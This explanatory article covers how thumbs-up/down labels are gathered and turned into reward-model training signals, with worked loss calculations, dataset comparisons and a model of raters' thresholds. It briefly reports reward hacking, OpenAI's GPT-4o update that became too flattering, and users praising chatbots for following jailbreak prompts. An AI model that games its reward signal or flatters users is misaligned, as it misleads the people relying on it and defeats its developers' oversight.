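# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for training reward models: how it is collected and what its labels can and cannot capture

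## What a thumbs label is and how it becomes a training signal

A thumbs label is a yes-or-no judgement on one response from an AI system. Someone asks a chatbot a question, reads the answer and presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the system stores the question, the answer and which button was pressed. Companies and researchers use many of these records to train reward models, which are programs that take a question and an answer and return a number meant to predict how highly people would rate the answer. That number then guides the chatbot's training.

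These chatbots are language models, which continue a text, the prompt, with a response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. After its first training, on huge amounts of web text, a model is still poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the methods described here, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then drifts into gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The response contains the right answer, but nothing in the model's training so far favours the sort of response a person would want.

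Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to supply that preference. Lambert describes three steps. Engineers first train the language model to follow instructions. Next they gather human judgements of its responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. Then they have the language model write new responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

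A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, replaced the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that produces a single number. The network still processes the prompt and response together, but it outputs a score, such as 1.7.

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, is the easiest place to see how the score changes the language model. The language model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. If the scores for four responses are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the algorithm subtracts their average, 1, and divides by their standard deviation, about 1.41, to get 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of the response with the positive number and lowers the probability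 of the one with the negative number, while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

No person checks the responses at this stage, so the language model can exploit the reward model's errors. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Because of this risk, DeepSeek ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable signal. In mathematics and much of programming, developers can avoid the problem by having a program check the answer. Lambert says most current innovation is in these areas and that RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Reward models fitted to human judgement still matter for advice, explanation and tone, where there is no correct answer for a program to check against.

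### Three kinds of label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Answer A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist about the specific tablets. Answer B is shorter. It says the combination is fine for most people and advises keeping to the dose on the packet.

A person creates a thumbs label by seeing a single answer and pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The record contains the question, the answer, and a 1 for up or a 0 for down. It doesn't include a second answer for comparison, and the chatbot may never have written one.

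A graded rating also applies to one answer at a time, but uses a scale with several steps. On a five-point scale, a nurse might give answer A a 5 and answer B a 2. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, says such ratings capture how strongly people approve, but warns that raters use the steps inconsistently and tend to choose scores near the middle.

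To make a preference pair, a person sees two answers to the same question together and picks one. The record contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not how much better the chosen answer was or whether either answer was good.

One person could produce all three without contradiction. Someone in a hurry might well give B a thumbs-up, then prefer A after seeing the two side by side.

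In most of the literature, "binary preference" refers to a pair of responses. The survey defines it as a choice between two candidate responses to one prompt, coded 1 or 0 according to which one wins. A thumb also has two values, and authors often call thumbs "binary feedback", so the two are easy to confuse. The survey also finds that binary preferences carry most of the information needed to recover what annotators collectively prefer, but that finding is about pairs, not thumbs. Below, "thumbs label" always means a judgement of a single response, and "preference pair" always means a choice between two.

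### Two training rules

To train a reward model on thumbs, one needs a rule that turns its score into a chance of a thumbs-up. The usual choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1. At z = 0 it gives exactly one half. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The rule is then

P(up) = σ(r(x, y)).

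Training compares this probability with what the person did. Let t be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −t · ln P(up) − (1 − t) · ln(1 − P(up)).

In words, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that actually arrived.

Say the reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The sigmoid converts these scores to a 0.88 chance of a thumbs-up for A and a 0.62 chance for B. If A then gets a thumbs-up, the loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If B gets a thumbs-down, the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is P(up) − t, where t is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Its size is 0.12 for A and 0.62 for B, so the thumbs-down lowers B's score about five times as strongly as the thumbs-up raises A's. Labels that had a low probability under the model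 change it most, and these will often include mistaken labels.

Lambert describes the same kind of loss for models that predict whether an answer is correct. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows either cross-entropy or squared error for 0-or-1 feedback on single responses.

Preference pairs call for a different rule, the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores counts:

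P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The scores from before differ by 1.5, so the model gives A a 0.818 chance of being picked. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.20. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.182, or 1.70, and training pulls the two scores towards each other.

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry probability stays the same. Under the logistic rule for thumbs, the same change would make both answers almost certain to get a thumbs-up. A score trained on thumbs therefore has a fixed zero, the point where thumbs-up and thumbs-down are equally likely. Training on pairs doesn't fix a zero, so it can establish that A is better than B without establishing whether A is good enough to show a user. *WildReward* (2026) tests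 a reward model on something close to this second judgement by having it predict, from the conversation and a single response, whether the user received the response well or badly.

The two rules are closer relatives than they look. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a "+1" from a person watching a robot as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. Leaving out a factor for how consistently people choose, that gives

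P(+1) = σ(r(done) − r(expected)),

which is Bradley-Terry with an unseen opponent. Set the expected reward to zero and the logistic rule for thumbs drops out. Whether one may set it to zero is another matter, since people expect different things, and expect different things of different prompts.

Developers use both pairwise comparisons and labels on single responses, sometimes in one system. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by another model rather than by paid people. It trained its safety reward model on single responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response marked safe or unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a helpfulness model and a safety model that both learned from annotators' pairs, so it seems that safety models, at least, can be trained on either kind of label.

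### Where good/bad labels came from

People were training software with praise and blame well before they were rating chatbots. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community where users could reward or punish it with typed commands. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. It learned the preferences of users who had clear ones, but its average reward fell over those five months, which Isbell and colleagues attribute partly to satisfied users who stopped giving feedback.

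Cobot's algorithm used the signals directly as reward, whereas *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) trained a model to predict them. A person watched an agent play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval of its moves. A simple linear model learned to predict that signal from how each move changed the board, and the agent then made whichever move had the highest predicted approval. This model was an early form of reward model, and Lambert counts the paper among the first to resemble modern RLHF. By its third game, the agent was clearing about 66 lines, while the best self-taught program in the comparison cleared 5 and the others cleared none. The self-taught programs could improve much further with more games, though, and one eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines, after 3,000 games.

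This early work met two problems that still affect thumbs data. The first is that missing feedback is hard to interpret. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did not update the model when the trainer gave no signal, because the trainer might have looked away or might have left satisfied. The second is that a trainer's standards can change. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so that a move praised early on would earn no praise later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) built a method around this second problem and criticized TAMER for assuming that feedback does not depend on the agent's current behavior.

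The field then largely switched to comparisons. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of agents playing Atari games, and later work on language models mostly had people choose between outputs or rank them.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) again used good/bad labels, this time for image generation. Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to generate 27,528 images from 2,700 prompts like "two green dogs in a city". Human labellers marked 46.5% of the images good and 48.5% bad, and skipped the other 5% as too hard to judge. They saw three images for a prompt at once, so they may have judged each image partly by comparison with the others. Lee and colleagues then trained a reward function to predict the labels, coded as 0 or 1, using squared error. Instead of using reinforcement learning,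 they retrained the image model on its own output, weighting each image by its predicted reward. The retrained model's images matched their prompts better, by up to 47% in human evaluation, but their visual quality was slightly lower.

They chose a yes-or-no label because they were asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were two green dogs. They expected rankings to work better for artistic or open-ended prompts. Most of what people ask a chatbot is open-ended, and the ibuprofen question falls somewhere between a yes-or-no question and an open-ended one.

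*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case of thumbs buttons on a public chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3. Visitors gave more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. This feedback was combined with crowdworkers' labels to build a reward model, which was used in training a successor. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the successor's responses good, against 85.3% for the original. Because the reward model also used crowdworkers' labels, the improvement cannot be attributed to the thumbs alone.

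Interest in thumbs data persists partly because paired comparisons are scarce. Pan and colleagues point out that pairs are hard to collect in a working product because the user has to stop and compare several responses, whereas likes and clicks arise in ordinary use. Paid comparisons are expensive to arrange, and the results rarely become public. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and many new teams skip human data altogether. BlenderBot 3, a research demonstration, collected more than twice as many pieces of feedback from ordinary users, rather than paid annotators, as DeepSeek had pairs for its helpfulness model. Most alignment research still assumes paired data, according to *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*,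 which proposes one of several methods that learn from unpaired thumbs. Companies have used thumbs anyway, sometimes with bad results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and named a new reward signal based on users' thumbs as one likely cause.

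## How thumbs labels are collected

Some thumbs labels come from product users pressing buttons, but many come from other sources. Paid annotators answer yes-or-no questions, researchers convert grades and comparisons that people gave for another purpose, and language models predict from a user's next message whether the user was satisfied. Every method produces the same kind of record, with a prompt, a response and a 1 or a 0. The 1 means something different in each case, but someone who downloads the file often cannot tell from the records which method produced them.

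### Buttons in a product

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all ask users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* notes. The person who asked the question rates a single response while busy with something else, and has no annotation guidelines to consult.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how this route works at Meta, where people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can attach an emoji reaction to the character's latest message. Nie and colleagues experimented with five signals: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" reaction, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. For most of these, they trained a separate model to predict whether the signal would occur, using the logistic rule and cross-entropy loss described above.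 Each model's input was the character's instructions, the conversation so far and the new response.

The developers interpret a thumbs-up as a sign of a "helpful or accurate response" and a thumbs-down as a sign of a poor, inaccurate or unhelpful one. But someone who gives a thumbs-up to a joke from a fictional character may only mean that it was funny.

The company has far more traffic than it can use, so Nie and colleagues selected from it before training. They filtered for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3% of the conversations, and ensured that at least 10% of the samples were first turns. They still found the user signals noisy and relied mainly on a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. They used only two of the signal models, those for thumbs-up and for continuing, and used them to choose examples for further training.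 They consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

### Paid annotators

Paid annotators follow written guidelines to judge responses that were usually meant for someone else. Meta's annotators see the character's description, the conversation and the latest response. The questions they answer changed over time, but always included whether the response refuses a harmless request and whether it repeats a stock phrase or pattern. Both are yes-or-no questions about specific faults rather than whether the response is good overall.

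The largest public collections of yes-or-no labels concern safety. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides safety labels for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, and its sibling project, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has labels for 265,000 more. For PKU-SafeRLHF, an annotator checks the question and answer against 19 categories of harm, from cybercrime to animal abuse, and may mark the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The single label therefore combines 19 judgements. It also covers the question and answer together, so a safe reply to a dangerous question counts as safe.

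On this project, GPT-4 suggests labels and gives its reasons, and the annotator then decides. Ji and colleagues added this step because human labels had remained inconsistent even after extensive training. They report that crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time and with the researchers 83.8% of the time. If the annotators had already read GPT-4's opinion, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the labels are right.

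A label on a single response can record information that a comparison leaves out. For a question in the dataset about how to break into a government database, annotators marked both answers unsafe, then picked the less harmful one. A preference pair alone would have recorded only which answer was less harmful, not that both were unsafe.

### Binarisation

In binarisation, a researcher applies a fixed rule to convert existing grades or preference pairs into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, without collecting new judgements.

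The usual way to convert preference pairs into thumbs labels is to give the chosen response a thumbs-up and the rejected one a thumbs-down. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* does this with two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara. The conversion adds a judgment the annotator never made, because one response gets a thumbs-down even if both are excellent. The terminology can also mislead, since the copy of UltraFeedback used in that paper has "binarized" in its name but contains chosen and rejected responses rather than thumbs labels.

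Grades need a cut-off. Suppose annotators grade 100 responses from 1 to 5, with these results:

| Grade | Responses | Label if 3 and above is up | Label if 4 and above is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | down | down |
| 2 | 20 | down | down |
| 3 | 30 | up | down |
| 4 | 30 | up | up |
| 5 | 10 | up | up |
| Share of ups | | 70% | 40% |

The annotators' opinions are the same in both datasets, but 30 of the 100 labels differ. A reward model that learned only the overall share of thumbs-up labels would give every response a score of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in the first case and ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, in the second. So the zero point of a score trained on thumbs depends on where the researcher put the cutoff.

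The cutoff also determines which differences in quality the model can learn. Under the stricter rule, where a thumbs-up requires a grade of at least 4, two responses to the same prompt graded 3 and 4 get different labels, so the model can learn to tell good responses from passable ones. The looser rule also counts a 3 as a thumbs-up, so those two responses get the same label, and the model learns to tell passable responses from poor ones, such as those graded 2.

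*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* converts HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset in which annotators graded responses from 0 to 4, into thumbs labels. Only a helpfulness score of 4 becomes a thumbs-up, so a 3 gets the same thumbs-down as a 0. Of the resulting 14,442 labels, 38.65% are thumbs-ups. To allow a fair comparison with a method that needs pairs, the conversion leaves out every prompt whose two responses had equal scores, even if both scored 4.

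*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, uses a different rule to get yes-or-no helpfulness labels from a related dataset in which annotators had written comments. It counts a response as a yes if all three annotators called it perfectly or mostly helpful, and as a no if they called it slightly helpful or not helpful. "Mostly helpful" is enough for a yes here, while the HelpSteer2 conversion turns everything below the top grade into a no. The term "binary helpfulness labels" can therefore refer to quite different standards in different papers.

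### The main public datasets

Most well-known public datasets began with labels other than thumbs. This table shows what the judges recorded and how to convert it to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Dataset | Who judged | What they recorded | Route to ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | One annotator per response | Five grades, each from 0 to 4 | Needs a cut-off |
| HelpSteer2 | At least three annotators per response | The same five grades, for 21,362 responses | Published conversion: 4 is up, the rest down |
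| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five annotators per pair | Which response is better and by how much, for 40,476 pairs | No verdict on either response alone |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Grades from 1 to 5 | Usually through pairs: chosen is up, rejected is down |
| BeaverTails | Human annotators | Safe or unsafe, for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs | Already yes or no |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators with suggestions from GPT-4 | Safe or unsafe, for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs | Already yes or no |

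The five HelpSteer grades cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the second version, NVIDIA cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two, to make the work less tiring, and increased the number of annotators from 200 to about 1,000. It then moved from grades to comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two responses on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. Scientific questions went to people with relevant degrees, and coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers.

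Annotators' verdicts in that project differed between the two vendors that supplied them. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated supplied them for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks at "better" on either side, while the verdicts of Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, but add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality.

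GPT-4, not people, graded the responses in *UltraFeedback* (2023). The template for instruction following gives GPT-4 four responses and a scale from 1, for an irrelevant response, to 5, for one that meets every requirement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* objects that such a dataset can be no better than its judge. GPT-4 picked the right response only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and it tends to prefer its own writing. A thumbs-up derived from UltraFeedback records GPT-4's approval, even if its file is labelled "human preferences".

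### Labels read from the next message

People who ignore the thumbs buttons still react in their messages, for example by writing "thanks" or repeating a request in capital letters. A language model can use these reactions to label conversations that nobody rated. These labels are the model's estimates of what users thought, and users generally don't know that their conversations are being labeled.

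In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users got free access to the models in exchange for sharing their logs. The researchers gave GPT-4 nine signs of satisfaction to look for, such as gratitude and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about a factual error. An earlier method had used GPT-4 to derive these signs from conversations with thumbs labels.

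GPT-4 detected satisfaction in 5,447 of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. Shi and colleagues put the share with any signal at about 12.8%. That equals the sum of the two counts, so the true share is a little lower if some conversations contain both signals. The signals are rarer among individual utterances, with 1.3% showing satisfaction and 4.4% showing dissatisfaction.

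Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which they describe as similar to human performance. Dissatisfaction was the more common label, so most of the labels this method collects are the less reliable ones.

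The published dataset contains 20,281 preference pairs rather than thumbs labels. In the GPT-4 version, the response that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarises what the user seemed to want and writes a better response to fit the summary. The user never saw that response, so only the complaint is real user feedback, and the approval is GPT-4's. In a check on 500 samples, GPT-4 as judge did not reliably favour the "preferred" responses until Shi and colleagues gave it the summary as a checklist. With the checklist, it judged over 70% of the responses written by GPT-4 to be closer to what the user wanted. The figure for smaller models was about 50%, and they discarded the smaller models' responses that failed.

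*WildReward*'s labels are closer to thumbs data because each one applies to a single response. The paper first examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then used a classifier to sort reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and told it to choose the neutral middle level when the evidence was weak. To find more positives, they counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. They also relabelled some neutral reactions as positive when the user had expressed approval in a nearby turn on the same subject, which added about 12,310 examples. This relabelling has limited support because they checked only 20 cases, of which 90% fitted.

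Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a naive rule would record that refusal as a bad response. The researchers also found and fixed about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of the final set of 186,000. Without the fix, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the uncorrected labels had trained it to score refusals low whether or not they were warranted. A small number of wrong labels can have this effect when nearly all of them are wrong in the same way and few other labels cover similar cases.

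Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are the most sceptical about this route. They hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They used one positive category and four negative ones: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for missing information. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second turns in WildChat and 43 of the 74 in LMSYS, after they removed one faulty conversation, but very little of it was positive.

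These rates are far above those in the other two studies, although all three used WildChat. Part of the gap may come from the small sample, but the definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues count a reworded request as negative feedback, while the *WildReward* classifier assigned a non-neutral level only on strong evidence. The measured rate of feedback therefore depends on what counts as feedback.

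Automatic labelling also did worse on complete conversations than on selected excerpts. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every turn, it found only 35.9% of the turns that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the turns it flagged contained feedback.

In both LMSYS and WildChat, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts picked at random. Liu and colleagues read these prompts and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with improper requests. Many of the praised responses in LMSYS answered "jailbreak" prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety training, and users praised the model to encourage it. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were the best written of all. The same praise can therefore be a good label in one collection and a harmful one in another.

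Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the inferred labels. They first used KTO, a method that learns from individual up or down labels instead of pairs of responses. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, Vicuna stayed at 6.09 with labels from LMSYS and reached 6.15 with labels from WildChat. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS labels and to 24.3 with the WildChat labels. Mistral did better, rising on MT-Bench from 3.09 to 3.88 with the LMSYS labels and to 5.08 with the WildChat labels. On WildBench, it gained almost nothing from the LMSYS labels but about 31 points from the WildChat labels.

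Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to the prompts that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained the small models on the results. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 with WildChat data, but it lowered both models' WildBench scores, whichever collection the data came from. They suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow such requests less closely. On WildBench, models trained on new responses to randomly chosen prompts did at least as well as those trained on new responses to prompts that had drawn complaints. Most of the improvement seems to have come from copying a stronger model rather than from the users' reactions.

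### What the judge is asked

Each collection method leaves its designer with choices, most obviously how to word the question. Someone in a hurry might call the short answer about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets helpful, while a nurse might say it is not safe. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* guidelines illustrate the difference between helpfulness and safety with instructions for building a bomb, which become more dangerous the more accurate and complete they are and the more closely they match the user's request.

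In HelpSteer2, the grades for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so asking about one gives nearly the same data as asking about the other. The correlation was 0.85 in the original HelpSteer, which used weaker models. Helpfulness and coherence have a correlation of only 0.50 in HelpSteer2, probably because almost every response was coherent, so the coherence grades varied little. The effect of a question's wording therefore depends on the responses being graded and can change as models improve.

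A thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone doesn't record the rater's reason. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues compare it with a vote on an internet forum, where the top comment is the funniest in some communities but tends to be the most correct on a mathematics forum. To attach a reason to every yes or no, they had a language model extract statements such as "clarity: yes" or "includes inline comments: no" from annotators' written comments, each with a supporting quotation. They kept a statement only if the other annotators had said something similar, which reduced 1.2 million statements to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label in 88.9% of cases. Reasons make a thumbs-down much more useful because a developer can separate complaints about a refusal from complaints about a mistake, but this version of the method needed people to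 write a paragraph about each response.

A rating can apply to a single response or to a whole conversation. Meta's thumbs apply to the latest message, and annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference judged only the last response in a conversation. If a user rates a whole conversation, the developer has to decide which responses earned the rating, and giving them all the same label will mislabel some of them. Labels inferred from the user's next message have a milder form of this problem. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback refers to the response just before it, but acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

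Without a way to skip, uncertain annotators have to guess, and their guesses look the same as firm opinions. Most projects therefore provide a way to withhold or discard a label, but they use it for different cases. PKU-SafeRLHF has a withdraw button for questions that are broken, highly subjective or beyond the annotator's knowledge. HelpSteer3-Preference has no option for a tie, but it lets annotators choose "neither response is valid" and drops the pair if even one of them does. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues removed the 13.8% of extracted statements that rated a response as "partially" meeting a standard, because "partially" could mean 10% or 90%. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from its users' reactions. A language model first decides whether the user gave a clear verdict, and scores the response only if they did. Sarcasm, silence, hedging and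 thanks for the effort rather than the result do not count as clear.

Such options make the remaining labels cleaner, but they also remove the borderline cases that would show where people draw the line between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

### When people judge, and how many of them

Meta's annotators either read a finished conversation and judge the last response, or chat with the character themselves and judge each response as it arrives. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs from both methods combined. Their final model matched the annotators' choices 74.6% of the time on finished conversations but only 65.0% of the time on live ones, a difference they attribute to the dynamic nature of live chat. Judgements made during a conversation, as users' thumbs are, therefore seem harder to predict than judgements made by a reader afterwards.

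The order in which responses are graded also affects the labels. HelpSteer2 annotators graded the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because Wang and colleagues found that this made the grades more consistent with each other. The second grade is therefore partly a comparison with the first response, whereas a product user normally has no other response to compare with.

Usually only one person rates a response in a product, because the model wrote it for that person. Paid projects can ask several people to rate each response, as HelpSteer2 did. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.465 (the weighting penalises large disagreements more heavily). It rose to 0.706 after the project clarified its guidelines, reviewed every annotation, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three most similar grades out of up to five. Dropping the responses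 on which people still disagreed raised it to 0.791. In all, the project discarded about half of its annotations. Some of the improvement is real, but some follows automatically from removing the ratings and responses on which people disagreed.

When several people grade a response, its thumbs label can depend on how their grades are combined. Say three people give a response 5, 5 and 2, and a thumbs-up requires at least 4. The average is 4, so the response gets a thumbs-up. A majority vote gives the same result, but a rule requiring unanimity drops the response. If the grades are 4, 4 and 3, the average is 3.67, so the response gets a thumbs-down unless someone rounds the average first, while a majority vote still gives a thumbs-up.

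Whether a developer needs several raters depends on whether the labels are for training or testing. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same preference pairs. On test pairs where all three agreed, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen opinion per pair scored 70.96%, one trained only on unanimous pairs scored 70.86%, and the untrained baseline scored 66.84%. When the test labels were single opinions, the trained models scored between 58.9% and 60.2% and the baseline scored 59.0%, so almost all of the improvement disappeared. One opinion per pair was enough for training, at least for judging how engaging a reply is, but too noisy for measuring the improvement. These labels compared pairs of replies, and a single thumb may well be noisier. *WildReward* found that, at equal dataset size, labels from ten times as many users gave better reward models, which favours collecting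 labels from more people over collecting more labels from each person.

### What happens to unrated responses

Most responses in a product get no rating, so the choice to drop unrated responses or count them as negatives can matter more than all the other choices in collecting labels. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 30 get a thumbs-up, 10 get a thumbs-down and 960 get nothing. If the developer drops the 960, 75% of the labels are positive and the average response looks good. If the developer counts the 960 as negatives, 3% of the labels are positive.

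Nie and colleagues use the second coding in their signal models. In the thumbs-up model, the label is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, so a thumbs-down is labeled the same as no reaction. A separate model handles thumbs-down. This coding is sensible for predicting whether a user will press the button but poor for finding out whether the user liked the response, because silence is as ambiguous here as it was with Knox and Stone's trainers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying text, another signal that companies can log. A user may be happy with a response and have no reason to copy it.

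*WildReward* instead drops the neutral reactions that remain after its search for hidden positives. This avoids treating them as complaints, but the reward model learns only from responses that users commented on, and about four in five follow-up messages in WildChat contain no such comment.

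## The unstated standard behind a thumbs-up

Two people can read the same answer, agree on how good it is, and still press different buttons because one of them expects more. A thumbs-up means the answer was good enough for this person on this question, but the record doesn't include the standard they applied.

That level is the person's rating threshold. It has at least two parts, since some people are harder to please than others and most people forgive more on some questions than on others. Write t_u for how demanding user u is, and b(x) for the allowance people make on prompt x, so that the threshold is t_u − b(x). A limerick would probably have a higher b than a question about drug doses. The logistic rule for thumbs then becomes

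P(up) = σ(r(x, y) + b(x) − t_u).

Here r is quality alone, whereas in the simpler rule from earlier, σ(r), the score also included people's standards. The logistic function allows for inconsistency, since the same answer seems slightly better to a person on some days than on others. Someone whose threshold exactly equals the answer's quality presses thumbs-up half the time.

Exam researchers have long used formulas like this. In the Rasch model, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the chance of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty). A many-facet version for graded work also subtracts the severity of the marker and of the criterion. This version reduces to the formula above when there are only two grades and the prompt replaces the criterion.

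### How a better answer can look worse

Suppose that, of the two answers about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, A has a quality of 1.0 and B a quality of 0.5, and that b is zero. A nurse with a threshold of 2 sees A, and someone in a hurry with a threshold of 0 sees B. The chance of a thumbs-up is σ(1.0 − 2) = 0.27 for A and σ(0.5 − 0) = 0.62 for B, so the worse answer is more than twice as likely to get one. Collecting thousands more labels in the same way would, if anything, make things worse, because the scores from a reward model that ignores thresholds would get closer to −1.0 for A and 0.5 for B.

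How much differences in strictness distort the ratings depends on who rates which answers. If both people rated both answers equally often, A would get a thumbs-up 50% of the time and B 40%, so A would correctly rank above B. When raters are assigned at random, differences in strictness become noise, which more data reduces. But users of a product choose their own questions, so nurses mostly judge answers to nurses' questions, and the ratings mix the effects of strictness and subject matter.

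A comparison avoids the problem. For one person on one prompt, A's total is 1.0 + b − t and B's is 0.5 + b − t. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so b and t cancel. The nurse and the person in a hurry both pick A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. (It is a coincidence of the numbers that B's chance of a thumbs-up was also 0.62.)

The calculation assumes that people are equally consistent in both tasks, which may not be true. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) multiply the reward by a coefficient for how consistently people choose, and argue for fitting it separately to each type of feedback. They studied demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops of a robot, not thumbs, and found that overestimating people's consistency did more harm than underestimating it. If users press thumbs more carelessly than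 they compare responses, the same difference in quality will produce a smaller difference in the rate of thumbs-up.

### What thumbs can and cannot separate

Even unlimited thumbs data would leave some of these quantities undetermined. Adding 3 to the quality of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from that prompt's b leaves every probability unchanged. Thumbs alone therefore can't show whether the answers to a prompt are good or people judge them leniently. A reward model can learn only the sum, r + b, which predicts acceptance rather than quality. Adding 3 to every response's quality and every user's threshold also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can only call a user strict relative to other users.

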